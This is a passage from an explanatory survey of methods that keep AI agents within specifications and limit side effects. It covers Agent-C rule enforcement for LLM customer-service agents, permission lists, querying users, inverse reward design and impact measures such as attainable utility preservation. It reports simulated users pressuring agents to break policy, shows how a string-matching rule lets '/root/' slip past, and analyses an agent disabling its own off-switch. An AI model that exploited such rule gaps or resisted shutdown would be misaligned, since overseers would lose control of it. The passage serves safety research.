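A rule can refer to the name of a tool, the arguments of a call and the outputs of earlier calls. It can also refer to the data behind the tools, such as who placed an order, but only through functions that the tools' developers supply. These functions correspond to a labelling function, and a rule can't depend on anything they leave out. The rules have variables, so one rule can cover every order in a shop. For example, a rule can allow the agent to look up an order only if it has already identified the customer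 by email and the order belongs to that customer.

When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the run could still comply with all the rules after that call. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. Like a shield, Agent-C gives the rules strict priority over the task.

The guarantee is weaker for clean-up duties. A rule can require the agent to close a file after opening it, but it can't require the closing to succeed, because rules about later calls can't refer to those calls' outputs. If the model tries to stop before carrying out a duty, the run ends in an error state, and the proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

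Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. They compared agents with and without it on conformance and utility. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the company's policy, and utility is the share that both follow the policy and complete the task.

| Model and setting | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
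|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The rules did not reduce utility in any of these cases. Their main drawback was that tasks took longer. With a smaller open model, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333. The rules were also not very hard to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into rules that gave the same conformance and utility as the handwritten ones when a small open model acted as the agent.

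In another 17 tasks per setting, simulated users tried to get the agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 29.4% of the retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. However, Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if it violates the policy and completes a sequence of actions from a list they wrote by hand, so with 100% conformance the harm rate is zero by definition. The experiment shows that Agent-C enforces the listed rules very well, but it doesn't measure harm that the policy doesn't mention.

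A rule can easily leave gaps. One of the paper's small examples forbids the agent from calling the deletion tool rm with the path "/root". The rule compares strings, so it would allow "/root/", which refers to the same folder. If the agent also had a tool for running arbitrary commands, it could delete the folder without calling the rm tool.

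## Treating unmentioned changes as forbidden, or asking first

A list of prohibitions leaves gaps because the robot may do anything the specification doesn't rule out. That default is a convention, and a designer can choose another. The coffee formula does not mention the vase, and a robot could treat the omission in three ways:

- as permission, so that it may break the vase;
- as a prohibition, so that it has to leave the vase as it found it;
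- as uncertainty, so that it has to be careful or ask, because the owner may or may not mind.

LTLf formulas and reward machines permit any change they don't mention unless someone adds a restriction. The other two defaults, forbidding unmentioned changes and asking first, have a longer history in logic and software engineering.

### The frame problem and "nothing else"

The frame problem began as a narrow technical problem in logic-based AI, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. In an example from 1969, someone looks up a phone number and then dials it. A program can't prove the call will go through unless it includes a statement that people who own a telephone still own it after opening the phone book. With n actions and m facts that can vary, an author might have to write n × m such statements.

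Programmers have a similar difficulty because they often specify a procedure by what must be true before and after it runs. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *And nothing else*, point out that this style has no way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". Programmers have to add the missing conditions by hand, which makes specifications long and hard to revise. Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, presents a method that removes this work. It infers what a routine may change from the conditions that must hold afterwards, then computes what the code actually changes.

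The logical problem is to describe what an action leaves unchanged, whereas the programming problem is to require the robot to leave it unchanged. "Driving across this cell leaves the vase intact" is a description, and it is false if the vase stands on the cell. "Leave the vase intact" is a demand, which the robot can obey or violate. A planner that assumes unlisted facts stay the same is using a description, and that assumption doesn't require it to keep them the same. If the description is wrong, it can even hide a violation of the demand.

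The phrase "and nothing else" in a program specification is a requirement, so it is closer to a restraint clause. But it is easier to meet in a program, where the code determines which variables change, than in an office, where people move chairs and batteries run down.

### A freeze clause for one variable

A freeze clause forbids any change to a variable from its initial value. For the condition of the vase, the clause is

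G broken ∨ G ¬broken.

The vase must be either broken at every position of the trace or intact at every position. This is stricter than the conditional prohibitions discussed earlier, because it also forbids the robot from mending a vase that was broken at the start. A variable with five values, such as the tidiness of the lab, needs five propositions and a clause with five parts.

Like conditional prohibitions, a long list of freeze clauses needs a large automaton if the starting values vary. But because the labelling function takes the states before and after each step, it can define a single proposition, "changed", that is true whenever a step gives any frozen variable a new value. The clause G ¬changed then needs only two automaton states, however many variables are frozen.

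As explained earlier, Weld and Etzioni's single constraint dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) doesn't prevent changes to P, but separate constraints on P(x) and ¬P(x) do. Their informal version of the rule, that no action may make the constraint false, doesn't help, because the contradiction is already false. Their planner may still have split the constraint in two, because they measure the work of checking a constraint by its length in conjunctive normal form, which splits it into parts joined by "and".

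Even the two separate constraints protect only what the agent knows at the start. If the agent doesn't know whether a vase is intact or broken, neither constraint applies to that vase. Weld and Etzioni avoid this case by assuming the agent has complete information.

### Why a total freeze blocks the task

A robot that may not change anything can't deliver coffee, because delivering it changes the robot's position. Forbidding changes to any variable therefore makes every task impossible unless it is already complete at the start.

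Freezing only the unmentioned variables works in the small gridworld. The labels depend on the robot's position, so the position counts as mentioned. The vase is the only other variable, and freezing it makes the robot take the detour. In a more detailed model, the first move also drains the battery and wears the tyres. If those variables are frozen, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, because moving changes them and standing still never delivers the coffee. The reward then gives the robot no reason to deliver the coffee.

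Other people's actions cause the same problem here as they do for G ¬broken. If a clause forbids changes to a shelf, it is violated when a colleague takes a book, unless it covers only changes the robot causes.

The author therefore has to add exceptions for the position, the battery, the tyres and the coffee in the pot. These exceptions form a list of permitted changes, often called a whitelist.

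### Which list fails more safely

If the author forgets to prohibit breaking the vase, the robot may break it, and nobody notices the omission until then. But if the author forgets to permit a change that the delivery requires, the owner notices on the first attempt, because the robot can't deliver the coffee.

Suppose a delivery requires ten kinds of change, and the author lists each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The robot can make the delivery on the first try with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Otherwise, the author adds the missing changes to the list and tries again. At the same 0.95 per item, a list of 100 prohibitions has a 0.6% chance of being complete, and the author gets no warning of the gaps.

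A permission list also limits what a robot can substitute for a forbidden action. A robot that isn't allowed to lock its colleague in can't push a cabinet against the door instead, unless somebody has permitted it to move cabinets.

Permission lists fail badly when doing nothing is itself harmful, as with a robot that has to bring a patient's medicine. They also fail when a permission is too broad. "The door may change" covers both opening the door and tearing it off its hinges, and an owner who is tired of refusals will be tempted to grant permissions like that. Zhang and colleagues mention narrower ones, such as allowing the robot to move a box only a short distance, or to leave interior doors open only while the exterior doors stay closed. Permissions can also be harmless individually but dangerous in combination, such as permission to turn off the sprinklers and permission to wedge open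 a fire door.

The remaining situation is where the model lacks the variable, since a freeze can't apply to a variable that doesn't exist.

### Asking about features

A robot that can ask its user questions doesn't need a complete list of permitted or forbidden changes. In Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method, the agent labels each feature of the state as free if it knows it may change it, locked if it knows it must not, and unknown otherwise. To the user, every feature is either free or locked. The agent treats unknown features as locked until it asks the user and gets permission to change them.

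To find the best policy under these restrictions, the agent solves a linear program. Each variable x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The program maximises the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a). One set of constraints keeps the variables consistent with how the environment behaves. Another sets x(s, a) to 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. The result is the best policy that never changes those features, if such a policy exists.

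Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, so the agent first works out which answers could matter. In the example with the switch, the quickest route dirties a carpet. Slower routes require moving one of two boxes and opening a door, and an even slower route goes around the boxes but needs the same door. The building also contains a third box and another closed door, but no optimal policy changes them, whatever the user would answer. Only the carpet, the first two boxes and the first door are therefore worth asking about.

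To find these features, the algorithm first plans as if every unknown feature were free and notes what the resulting policy changes. It then locks different subsets of those features and plans again, until it finds no new ones. Four relevant features have 16 subsets, but the algorithm can skip 11 of them because earlier results settle them.

#### Choosing a question by minimax regret

The 2018 paper assumes that the agent already has one safe policy and may ask a single question about at most k features. Let u(q, c) be the value of the best safe policy after the user answers a question about the set of features q, when c is the set of features that are really free. The maximum regret of q is

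MR(q) = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)],

where the maximum runs over every other question q′ of the same size and every possible c. It measures how much the agent could lose by asking q instead of the best alternative. The agent asks the question with the lowest maximum regret.

Suppose the office robot can reach its goal in 6 steps through the vase, in 8 steps across a rug, or in 12 steps without touching anything, and that it may ask about one object. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the vase is locked and the rug is free. The robot then takes 12 steps when asking about the rug would have allowed 8, a regret of 4. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is locked and the vase is free. The robot then takes 12 steps when asking about the vase would have allowed 6, a regret of 6. The robot therefore asks about the vase, which has the smaller worst-case regret.

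This rule does not depend on how likely the owner is to agree. Most owners would refuse to let a robot break a vase, so asking about it will probably be wasted, while many would let the robot cross the rug. A wasted question takes time, but the robot won't break the vase because it still treats the vase as locked.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, in 1,500 trials. The robot generally preferred to walk on carpet but didn't know which carpets it was allowed to dirty. The left column and top row never had carpets, so a safe route always existed. Like an exhaustive search, the algorithm always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, and as k grew it needed much less computation than the search. A greedy method did nearly as well for small k. It was furthest behind when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant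 carpets, where the choice of carpets matters most.

In a further test, each carpet was free with probability p. The minimax method did better than the greedy method for intermediate values of p. When p was very low, questions rarely helped, so the choice of method hardly mattered. When p was close to 1, the greedy method did about as well as the minimax method.

The method can also handle features that the robot may change temporarily. In experiments with doors of this kind, the robot using the greedy method asked whether a door was locked and whether it had to close the door again. With the minimax method, it asked about the door and a carpet instead, because closing a door takes only one more step, while permission to cross the carpet could save more.

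#### When no safe policy is known

A robot in a new building may have no safe route to its goal. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies this case. Standing still would otherwise count as safe because it changes nothing, so the robot must also reach its goal with at least a given frequency. It asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Given the probability that each feature is free to change, it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

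For instance, suppose both routes to the office go through a closed door, after which one crosses a rug and the other a lawn. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the rug and the lawn are each free with probability 0.6. A simple method asks first about the rug or the lawn, because that is the most likely permission on the most likely route, and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first needs 1.7 on average, because half the time the answer is no, which rules out both routes.

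The general method tracks progress toward showing either that a safe route exists or that none does. A safe route exists if the user has freed at least one feature in every minimal set of features that would block all the routes if locked. In the example, these sets are {door} and {rug, lawn}. No safe route exists if every route contains a locked feature. One heuristic picks the question with the greatest expected progress toward the two conclusions combined. Another, slower to compute, also estimates which conclusion is more likely. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and the rug and lawn with probability 0.1 each, the slower heuristic starts with the rug and needs 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 for the other.

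Zhang and colleagues ran both heuristics on grids with 10 to 14 carpets. Both heuristics needed almost as few questions as the optimal strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question when there were 14 carpets. On a larger grid with 40 carpets, the slower heuristic again came closest to the fewest questions possible.

Both papers rely on a list of features that the robot can track and the user can understand. They also assume that the robot knows how its actions affect every feature, that nobody else changes anything, and that permission for one feature reveals nothing about another. A robot with an accurate model of the vase will spare it or ask about it, but the robot can't ask if its model leaves the vase out.

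### A reward as evidence of what its designer wants

A robot can also draw conclusions from the specification itself by considering where the author expected it to apply. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a robot whose designer expects it to meet grass and dirt paths. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalize because the designer never thought of it.

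Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. The probability of a written reward, given the true one, is proportional to

exp(β · V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and a higher β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

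Suppose a designer can write a coffee reward with or without a penalty for breaking a vase. A delivery adds 1 to the true reward, the detour around the vase subtracts 0.1, and breaking the vase subtracts either 0 or 1. The robot initially assigns each of those two values a probability of 50%. If the training office has no vase, both written rewards lead to the same behaviour there, so a missing penalty is no evidence about whether the vase matters, and the probability that it does stays at 50%.

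If the training office had a vase on the short route, however, a designer who cared about the vase would have had a strong reason to include the penalty. With β = 5, such a designer omits the penalty with probability 1.1%, compared with 62% for one who doesn't care. The probability that the vase matters falls to 1.7%, and a robot that maximises expected reward breaks the vase.

So this method can treat an omission as permission when the designer had the chance to notice the problem. That is reasonable if the designer watched the training runs closely, but the robot gets the same evidence from a designer who overlooked the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and doesn't cover systematic errors.

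Knowing what is uncertain doesn't by itself make the robot careful, because a robot that maximises expected reward behaves as if the average of the possible rewards were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw samples of possible rewards and have the robot choose the path with the best worst case among them. The worst case depends on which reference point is set to zero reward. If it is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the average of the features the robot would have met in training.

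Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design by training on grids that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, then adding lava to 5% of the cells. Robots that took the reward literally often drove onto the lava, while those that used inverse reward design largely avoided it. But this caution applies to everything new, so the robot would also avoid a pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this.

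### Planning with several candidate formulas

Shah, Li and Shah (2020) point out in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* that inverse reward design handles only rewards that depend on the current state. They instead give the robot a probability distribution over LTL formulas, which can come from demonstrations. If a teacher always puts the dishes on a table before the cutlery, the order may be a rule or a coincidence, and the robot should consider both possibilities.

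For the vase, suppose the vocabulary contains "broken" and there are two candidates. With probability 0.7 the right formula is F(coffee ∧ F office), and with probability 0.3 it is the same formula with G ¬broken added. Shah and colleagues define four criteria for satisfying a belief:

- **Most likely** uses only the most probable formula. The vase has no protection.
- **Maximum coverage** satisfies as many candidates as possible. The detour satisfies both, so the robot takes it.
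- **Minimum regret** adds the probability of each formula that the run satisfies and subtracts the probability of each one that it violates. The detour scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 and the vase route 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- **Chance constrained** keeps the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ. With δ = 0.3 it drops the clause about the vase, and with δ = 0.1 it keeps it.

Under minimum regret without discounting, the robot takes the detour even if the stricter formula has a probability of only 1%, because avoiding the vase doesn't reduce the return. With discounting at 0.9 per step, the vase route has the higher return whenever the stricter formula's probability is below 9.5%.

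A program can translate the whole belief into one reward machine, so ordinary learning methods apply. Shah and colleagues tested this on setting a dinner table with eight objects, three of which were stacked and so had to be placed in a fixed order. From 30 demonstrations, an earlier method had produced 25 candidate formulas. The correct formula was the fourth most probable, and the most probable one lacked an ordering rule.

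| Criterion | Formulas used | Reward-machine states | Rule violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

This is direct evidence that an agent trained on an incomplete formula can break the missing rule. About half the runs under "most likely" did so. Adding a few candidate formulas prevented nearly all of these violations but also restricted the robot's choices. Under minimum regret, it used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders.

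That restriction motivated a follow-up, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, in which Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) note that a robot trying to satisfy many candidate formulas may be over-constrained. Their way of learning from demonstrations contributes to this, because a demonstration that satisfies two formulas shifts the odds towards the stricter one by a factor of two for each additional clause. Five demonstrations that leave a vase intact would turn even odds into 32 to 1 in favour of G ¬broken, even if the teacher never went near the vase. In inverse reward design, by contrast, training without vases provides no evidence about them.

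Their remedy is to have the robot carry out the run whose acceptability is most uncertain and ask the teacher to judge it. In a study where people taught a robot to set a table, the formulas it learned had an average similarity of 0.86 to the correct specification, where 1 is a perfect match. Misplacing a fork is harmless, but a robot that is unsure whether breaking the vase is acceptable may break it in order to ask. For irreversible effects, it would have to show the run in a simulation or ask in words, as in Zhang and colleagues' method.

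### A vase that the model leaves out

The approaches differ most when information about the vase is missing. The table below assumes that the short route through the vase has the higher return and that the robot has not yet received an answer to any question. In the middle column, the state includes the vase's condition but the task's propositions do not. In the last column, the agent's model does not include the vase.

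| Treatment of the omission | Vase in the state only | Vase missing from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Freeze on every variable without a permission | Takes the detour | Breaks it |
| Questions about unknown features | Takes the detour or asks | Breaks it without asking |
| Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | Takes the detour if the training office had no vase | Depends on its sensor readings |
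| Belief over formulas | Breaks it | Breaks it |

A belief over formulas fails even in the middle column. Shah and colleagues assume a known, finite set of propositions and a known labelling function, so if no proposition depends on the vase, no candidate formula can protect it. The freeze works in that column because its "changed" proposition is defined over the whole state, so somebody has to extend the labelling function to include it.

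Inverse reward design is the only approach here that has some chance of avoiding a hazard nobody has represented. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numerical sensor readings per cell. Lava produced unfamiliar readings, which many of the reward functions that fitted the training environment would have penalized, so the worst-case planner avoided cells with those readings.

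The robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes classified lava as target, which removed the sign that the lava was unfamiliar. A labelling function that gives the vase's cell the empty label likewise removes the sign that the vase is unfamiliar.

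## What impact measures count

Restraint clauses, permission lists and questions to the user all deal with particular variables. An impact measure instead gives a single number for how much the agent has changed the world, or how much it has changed what people and machines can still do. The agent loses reward in proportion to that number. The designer doesn't have to foresee a side effect such as a broken vase, but does have to choose the propositions, tasks or people that a program uses to calculate the number.

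### Counting changed variables

The simplest measure counts the variables that differ at the end of a run. Klassen and colleagues define it for planners, where a proposition that can change its truth value is called a fluent. The initial state I and the goal G are both sets of fluents. A plan has a *fluent side effect* for each fluent f that meets one of these conditions:

- f is false in I and true at the end, and G does not contain f;
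- f is true in I and false at the end.

A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with as few of these side effects as possible.

Only the first condition exempts the goal, because goals in this notation can list only fluents that must be true. Suppose the robot starts at the door and its goal is "at the office". Its arrival is exempt, but "at the door" becomes false, and that counts as one side effect. This is harmless because the planner only compares plans, and every successful plan has this same side effect.

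In the vase example, both routes end at the office, so the count is one higher for the route that breaks the vase, and the planner picks the detour. The count ignores anything that happens between the first state and the last, so a robot that breaks the vase and then mends it has the same count as one that never touched it. But a robot that mends a vase somebody else broke does have a side effect by this count.

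The count also depends on how the modeller divided the world into fluents. If the model has one fluent for the vase and one for each door, leaving two doors open counts as worse than breaking the vase. If it has separate fluents for the broken vase, the shards and the spilled water, breaking the vase counts as worse. Klassen and colleagues suggest giving some fluents more weight, but then the designer is again judging fluents one by one.

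### Counting blocked goals and disrupted plans

Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a side effect is harmful often depends on the people or machines it affects. They therefore also count what others can no longer do. In their setting, one agent carries out its whole plan, and then another agent acts.

A goal Ĝ is achievable by agent i in state s if some sequence of i's own actions leads from s to a state where Ĝ is true. Let s₀ be the initial state and s_π the state in which the plan π ends. The plan has a *goal side effect* on agent i if

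Ĝ is achievable by i in s₀ but not in s_π.

To score a plan, the designer supplies a list H of pairs, each consisting of a goal and an agent that might pursue it, with a weight w for each pair. The score is

Σ w(Ĝ, i) · [Ĝ is unachievable by i in s_π],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

A *policy side effect* is defined with a particular policy ρ instead of "some sequence of actions". It occurs if following ρ would reach Ĝ from s₀ but not from s_π. The score has the same form, with a list of goal-policy pairs.

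#### The Canadian wildlife example

A robot truck has to drive to a factory across a grid it shares with a beaver and a raccoon. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter oily cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If each of these three goals has a weight of 1, the direct route has a goal score of 3, because the oil cuts the animals off from all three places.

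The truck can clean up to three cells. In Klassen and colleagues' illustration, it takes a route and cleans some cells after reaching them. The beaver can then still get to the tree and the raccoon to the fountain, so the goal score falls to 1. But the raccoon can no longer follow its original path to the fountain, so the truck has disrupted two of the animals' three plans, and the policy score is 2.

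A plan that blocks a goal always has policy side effects, because it disrupts every policy that would have reached that goal. But a plan can disrupt a policy without blocking its goal, as the raccoon's new path shows. Avoiding policy side effects saves other agents the effort of replanning, but the designer has to know both the agents' goals and how they intend to reach them.

Counting fluents gave little protection here. An ordinary planner's plan had 17 fluent side effects and the fluent-preserving plan had 13, but both blocked all three goals. The planner that minimised policy side effects found a plan that disrupted only one of the animals' plans.

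#### Computing the plans

Klassen and colleagues translate each problem into another one that existing planners can solve by minimising cost. For fluents, the translated problem works as follows:

1. The robot reaches its original goal, and a special action then prevents it from acting further.
2. For each fluent outside the goal, the planner has to add one bookkeeping action. A free action is available if the fluent has its initial value, and an action that costs 1 is available if it has changed.
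3. The total cost is the number of fluent side effects, so the cheapest plan has the fewest.

For policies, a program works backwards through the other agent's plan to find the conditions under which the remaining steps would still succeed. The bookkeeping action adds no penalty if one of these conditions holds. For goals, the planner saves a copy of the final state, tries to reach each goal with the other agent's actions, and returns to the copy before trying the next. Giving up on a goal adds that goal's weight as a penalty. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the optimal solutions to all three translated problems correspond to the plans with the lowest scores.

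The tests covered 12 problems about wildlife, aircraft carrying passengers, robots painting floor tiles, and hoists moving crates. On one floor-painting problem, the ordinary plan disrupted 8 of the other robots' plans, the fluent-preserving plan 5, and the policy-preserving plan 1. On another, the fluent-preserving plan changed 2 fluents instead of 6 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable, so a plan that changes less can do more harm.

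Goal-preserving planning took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. In one crate problem, tripling the number of objects by adding irrelevant ones raised the translation time from about 1 second to 50. This slowdown matters because a measure needs a detailed model to detect unexpected damage.

The scores cover only goals that others might pursue immediately after the plan ends, and the method doesn't handle agents that act at the same time. Klassen and colleagues also warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt the environment further and block goals that aren't on the list.

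### Rewards for future tasks

An impact measure can count the future tasks that a reinforcement-learning agent is still able to do. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) treat the current task as the first of two in the same environment. The second task is unknown, so the agent earns an additional reward for remaining able to do many possible tasks.

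Each future task i is to reach a particular state gᵢ. If the agent needs Nᵢ(s) steps to get there from s, the value of the task is

Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

With γ = 0.9, a goal state three steps away has a value of 0.729, and an unreachable one has a value of 0. The additional reward in state s is

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of task i and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same probability of being the goal, so nobody has to write a list of tasks.

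The office grid with one vase has 216 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach up to 215 of them, all except the one where it stands on the vase's cell with the vase unbroken. After breaking the vase, it can reach only 108. If the state also recorded whether a note on somebody's desk was torn, tearing the note would also put about half the states out of reach. Apart from discounting, the measure gives the two kinds of damage equal weight.

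Rewarding these abilities can also lead the agent to interfere with other people. If a person is about to eat some sushi, any future task involving the sushi will soon become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by calculating the state s′ that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have produced by that time. In a deterministic environment, they replace Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), so the agent gains nothing by preserving a possibility that would have disappeared under that policy.

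They compared this reward with a simpler one that agents get for being able to return to the starting state. The agents had to reach a goal or collect coins in small gridworlds, and the table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Additional reward | Vase in the path | Box in the path | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
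| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural-network estimate | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start works for the vase, because the agent has a reversible way around it. In the box environment, the agent can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes the box, so it loses that reward on every route and takes the fastest one, which leaves the box stuck in a corner. The future-task agent pushes the box sideways, since some possible tasks involve moving it again.

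### Attainable utility preservation

Another way to avoid a handwritten list is to generate reward functions at random. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) do this in *Conservative Agency*, with a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent learns how much reward it could obtain under each of several auxiliary reward functions, and it receives a penalty for actions that change those amounts.

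Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return the agent could get on the i-th auxiliary reward after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty and its scale are

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent receives R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)/scale(s), where R is the task reward and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 to the robot if it does nothing. Driving into the vase lowers one to 4 and the other to 9.9. The penalty is 6.1 and the scale is 20, so the robot loses 0.305λ. If it instead takes a step away from the vase that changes each value by 0.1, it loses 0.01λ.

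The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch increases the agent's ability to earn almost every auxiliary reward, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalise this.

Comparing a single action with a single step of inaction can miss much of a delayed effect. Suppose the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Waiting one step has a value of 249, because Qᵢ is calculated as if the agent acts optimally afterwards, which means disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch rather than remaining inactive changes the value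 by almost 250. Turner and colleagues corrected this by using a model of the environment to compare the two choices when each is followed by several more steps of inaction.

With this correction, the method produced the desired behaviour in all five gridworlds. The agents avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt and stopping a pallet. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests, and a version of the method without the model failed only the off-switch test. The auxiliary rewards assigned random numbers to states, and as few as five were enough.

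*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, which has billions of states. The agent's single auxiliary reward was the output of a neural network trained to compress its observations into one number. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent caused 39% of a standard agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. In a task that involved removing cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. An agent with a simple penalty for differences from the initial state avoided more of them in that task but earned less reward.

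*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (March 2025) still described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they need observable states. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since replaced the auxiliary values with scores from any source, including smaller language models, and tested the resulting penalty on coding agents. Their method doesn't require computing values for every auxiliary reward, but its penalty depends on what the scorers detect.

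### Rewards that depend on other agents

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation both protect the agent's own options. Those options can differ from the options people have. A tall robot that puts a cup on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter person can't.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the agent according to how well others can do after it finishes. The designer supplies a set of value functions V, each giving the return that some other agent could expect from a state, and a probability P(V) for each. On the last step, which leads to state s′, the agent receives

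α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · F(s′),

where r is its own reward, α₁ and α₂ are weights, and F(s′) is one of the following:

- the expected value, Σ P(V) · V(s′);
- the worst case, the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability;
- the expected value without credit for improvements, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

The choice affects who benefits. In one gridworld, six agents want to play with the same doll, one after another. Under the expected value, the first agent leaves the doll near the majority. Under the worst case, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the least distance to travel. Under the third version, it returns the doll to where it found it, because leaving the doll anywhere else would make things worse for one of the others.

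In a kitchen experiment, a robot prepared a meal before another cook used the room. The table shows how many extra steps the robot took and how many the next cook needed. The middle column gives results for a method adapted from Krakovna and colleagues, in which the robot considers how well it could do the next task itself.

| Scenario | Own reward only | Robot's own future ability | Next cook's ability |
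|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge so that food doesn't spoil | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Clean up peanut traces before a cook with an allergy arrives | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Put the salt back within reach | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheat the oven for the next cook | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

A robot without an allergy needs only one step to clean the kitchen for its own future use, but the next cook needs it disinfected, which takes two steps. Similarly, the tall robot left the salt on the top shelf when it considered only its own reach.

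Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate value functions could make the agent fail to accommodate other people, or even harm them. People whose value functions are not included get no protection. This can matter even when an assistant is helping somebody. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies the side effects on a bystander when an assistant tries to maximise one person's control over the environment.

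### Writing protected abilities as formulas

The language that defines the robot's task could also define the abilities it should leave intact. Let ψ₁, …, ψₙ be LTLf formulas, each describing something a particular person might want to do. Let pₖ(s) be the highest probability with which that person could satisfy ψₖ, starting from state s. If a run begins in s₀ and ends in s, the penalty is

Σ wₖ · max(0, pₖ(s₀) − pₖ(s)),

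where wₖ is the weight of the k-th ability.

In the locked-room example, the formula F outside can describe the colleague's ability to leave the building. The highest probability of satisfying it is 1 while the colleague is free and 0 after the robot locks the door. With a weight of 1 and no discounting, locking the door gives the robot a total of 1 − 1 = 0, while leaving the colleague free gives an expected total of 0.9, so the robot leaves the door unlocked. Pushing a cabinet against the door would incur the same penalty, although the formula mentions neither locks nor cabinets.

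The earlier clause G colleague_can_leave covers the same cases, but its proposition refers to an ability, so somebody has to write a detector for that ability. Here, a program calculates it from a model of what the colleague can do.

Goal side effects are the special case in which the environment is deterministic and every ψₖ has the form F g. Each probability is then 1 or 0, and the penalty equals the goal score. Formulas can also describe abilities that no single goal state captures. For example, at_desk U lunch describes working at a desk without interruption until lunch. If the robot sets off the fire alarm and the colleague has left the desk when the run ends, the probability of satisfying this formula falls from 1 to 0.

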